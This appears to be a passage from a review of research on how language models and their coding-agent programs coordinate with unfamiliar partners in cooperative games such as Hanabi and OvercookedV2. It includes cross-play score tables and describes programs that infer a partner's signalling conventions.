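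Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between teams of only Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. Separately trained self-play agents, by contrast, often score much worse when they are paired. This may be because the language models relied less on private codes than those agents do, which would also help explain their modest scores. But teams kept their points after losing all three lives, which makes failures look less severe.

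A small model can learn some of a stronger model's habits through training. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on games played by o3 and Grok 3 Mini. It then began to hint 1s early and play them, which it had rarely done before, and its score rose by about 21%. A separate version, trained by reinforcement learning on ratings of possible moves, gained 7.5 points.

More recent models can write programs that play better. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports how well these programs played with new partners, including a bot that follows H-Group's basic conventions. The researchers gave some models a written guide to those conventions.

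| Agent | With another run | With imitators of human play | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

Even without the guide, Claude Fable 5.1 did much better with the H-Group bot than off-belief learning did, though the two did about equally well with imitators of human play. Claude also answered most questions about H-Group's conventions correctly, so it may have used conventions it had learned from text. Such knowledge can help when the partner follows the same written conventions, but Cat and Dog had no established convention for the models to recall.

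An agent that knows a convention must also be able to tell whether its partner will use it. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed none of the available finesses without the guide and 32% with it. The researchers then trained neural networks through self-play, rewarding them for matching the actions of programs that followed the guide. The networks trained to match GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 24.1 when paired with networks from other training runs and 22.0 when paired with the H-Group bot. Agents trained through self-play can therefore refine a human convention instead of inventing their own.

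### Working out which cue matters

Some of the newest programs try to learn a partner's code during play. For one OvercookedV2 kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program in which the cook who can see the recipe stands on the left and faces left for one recipe, and stands on the right and faces right for the other. The second cook starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour instead of assuming that the partner will use this code. The explanations differ in whether position or facing direction indicates the recipe, and in which recipe each position or direction stands for. One explanation is that the partner is giving no useful signal.

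After each delivery, the cook gives more weight to those of these explanations that fit what happened. With its own partner, position and direction always agree, so the cook cannot tell which one matters, but either explanation leads to the right soup. With a stranger who changes only one of them, the cook can learn from the deliveries which to follow. Claude Fable 5.1's programs had their highest cross-play average in this kitchen, though the tests do not show how much of that came from learning the code.

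GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for another kitchen in which the informed cook adapts too. This cook places a marker, watches which ingredient its partner adds to the pot, and reuses markers that led to the right ingredient. If the partner does nothing, the cook tries a different marker. If the partner starts to respond differently to a familiar marker, the cook discards what it has learned and starts over.
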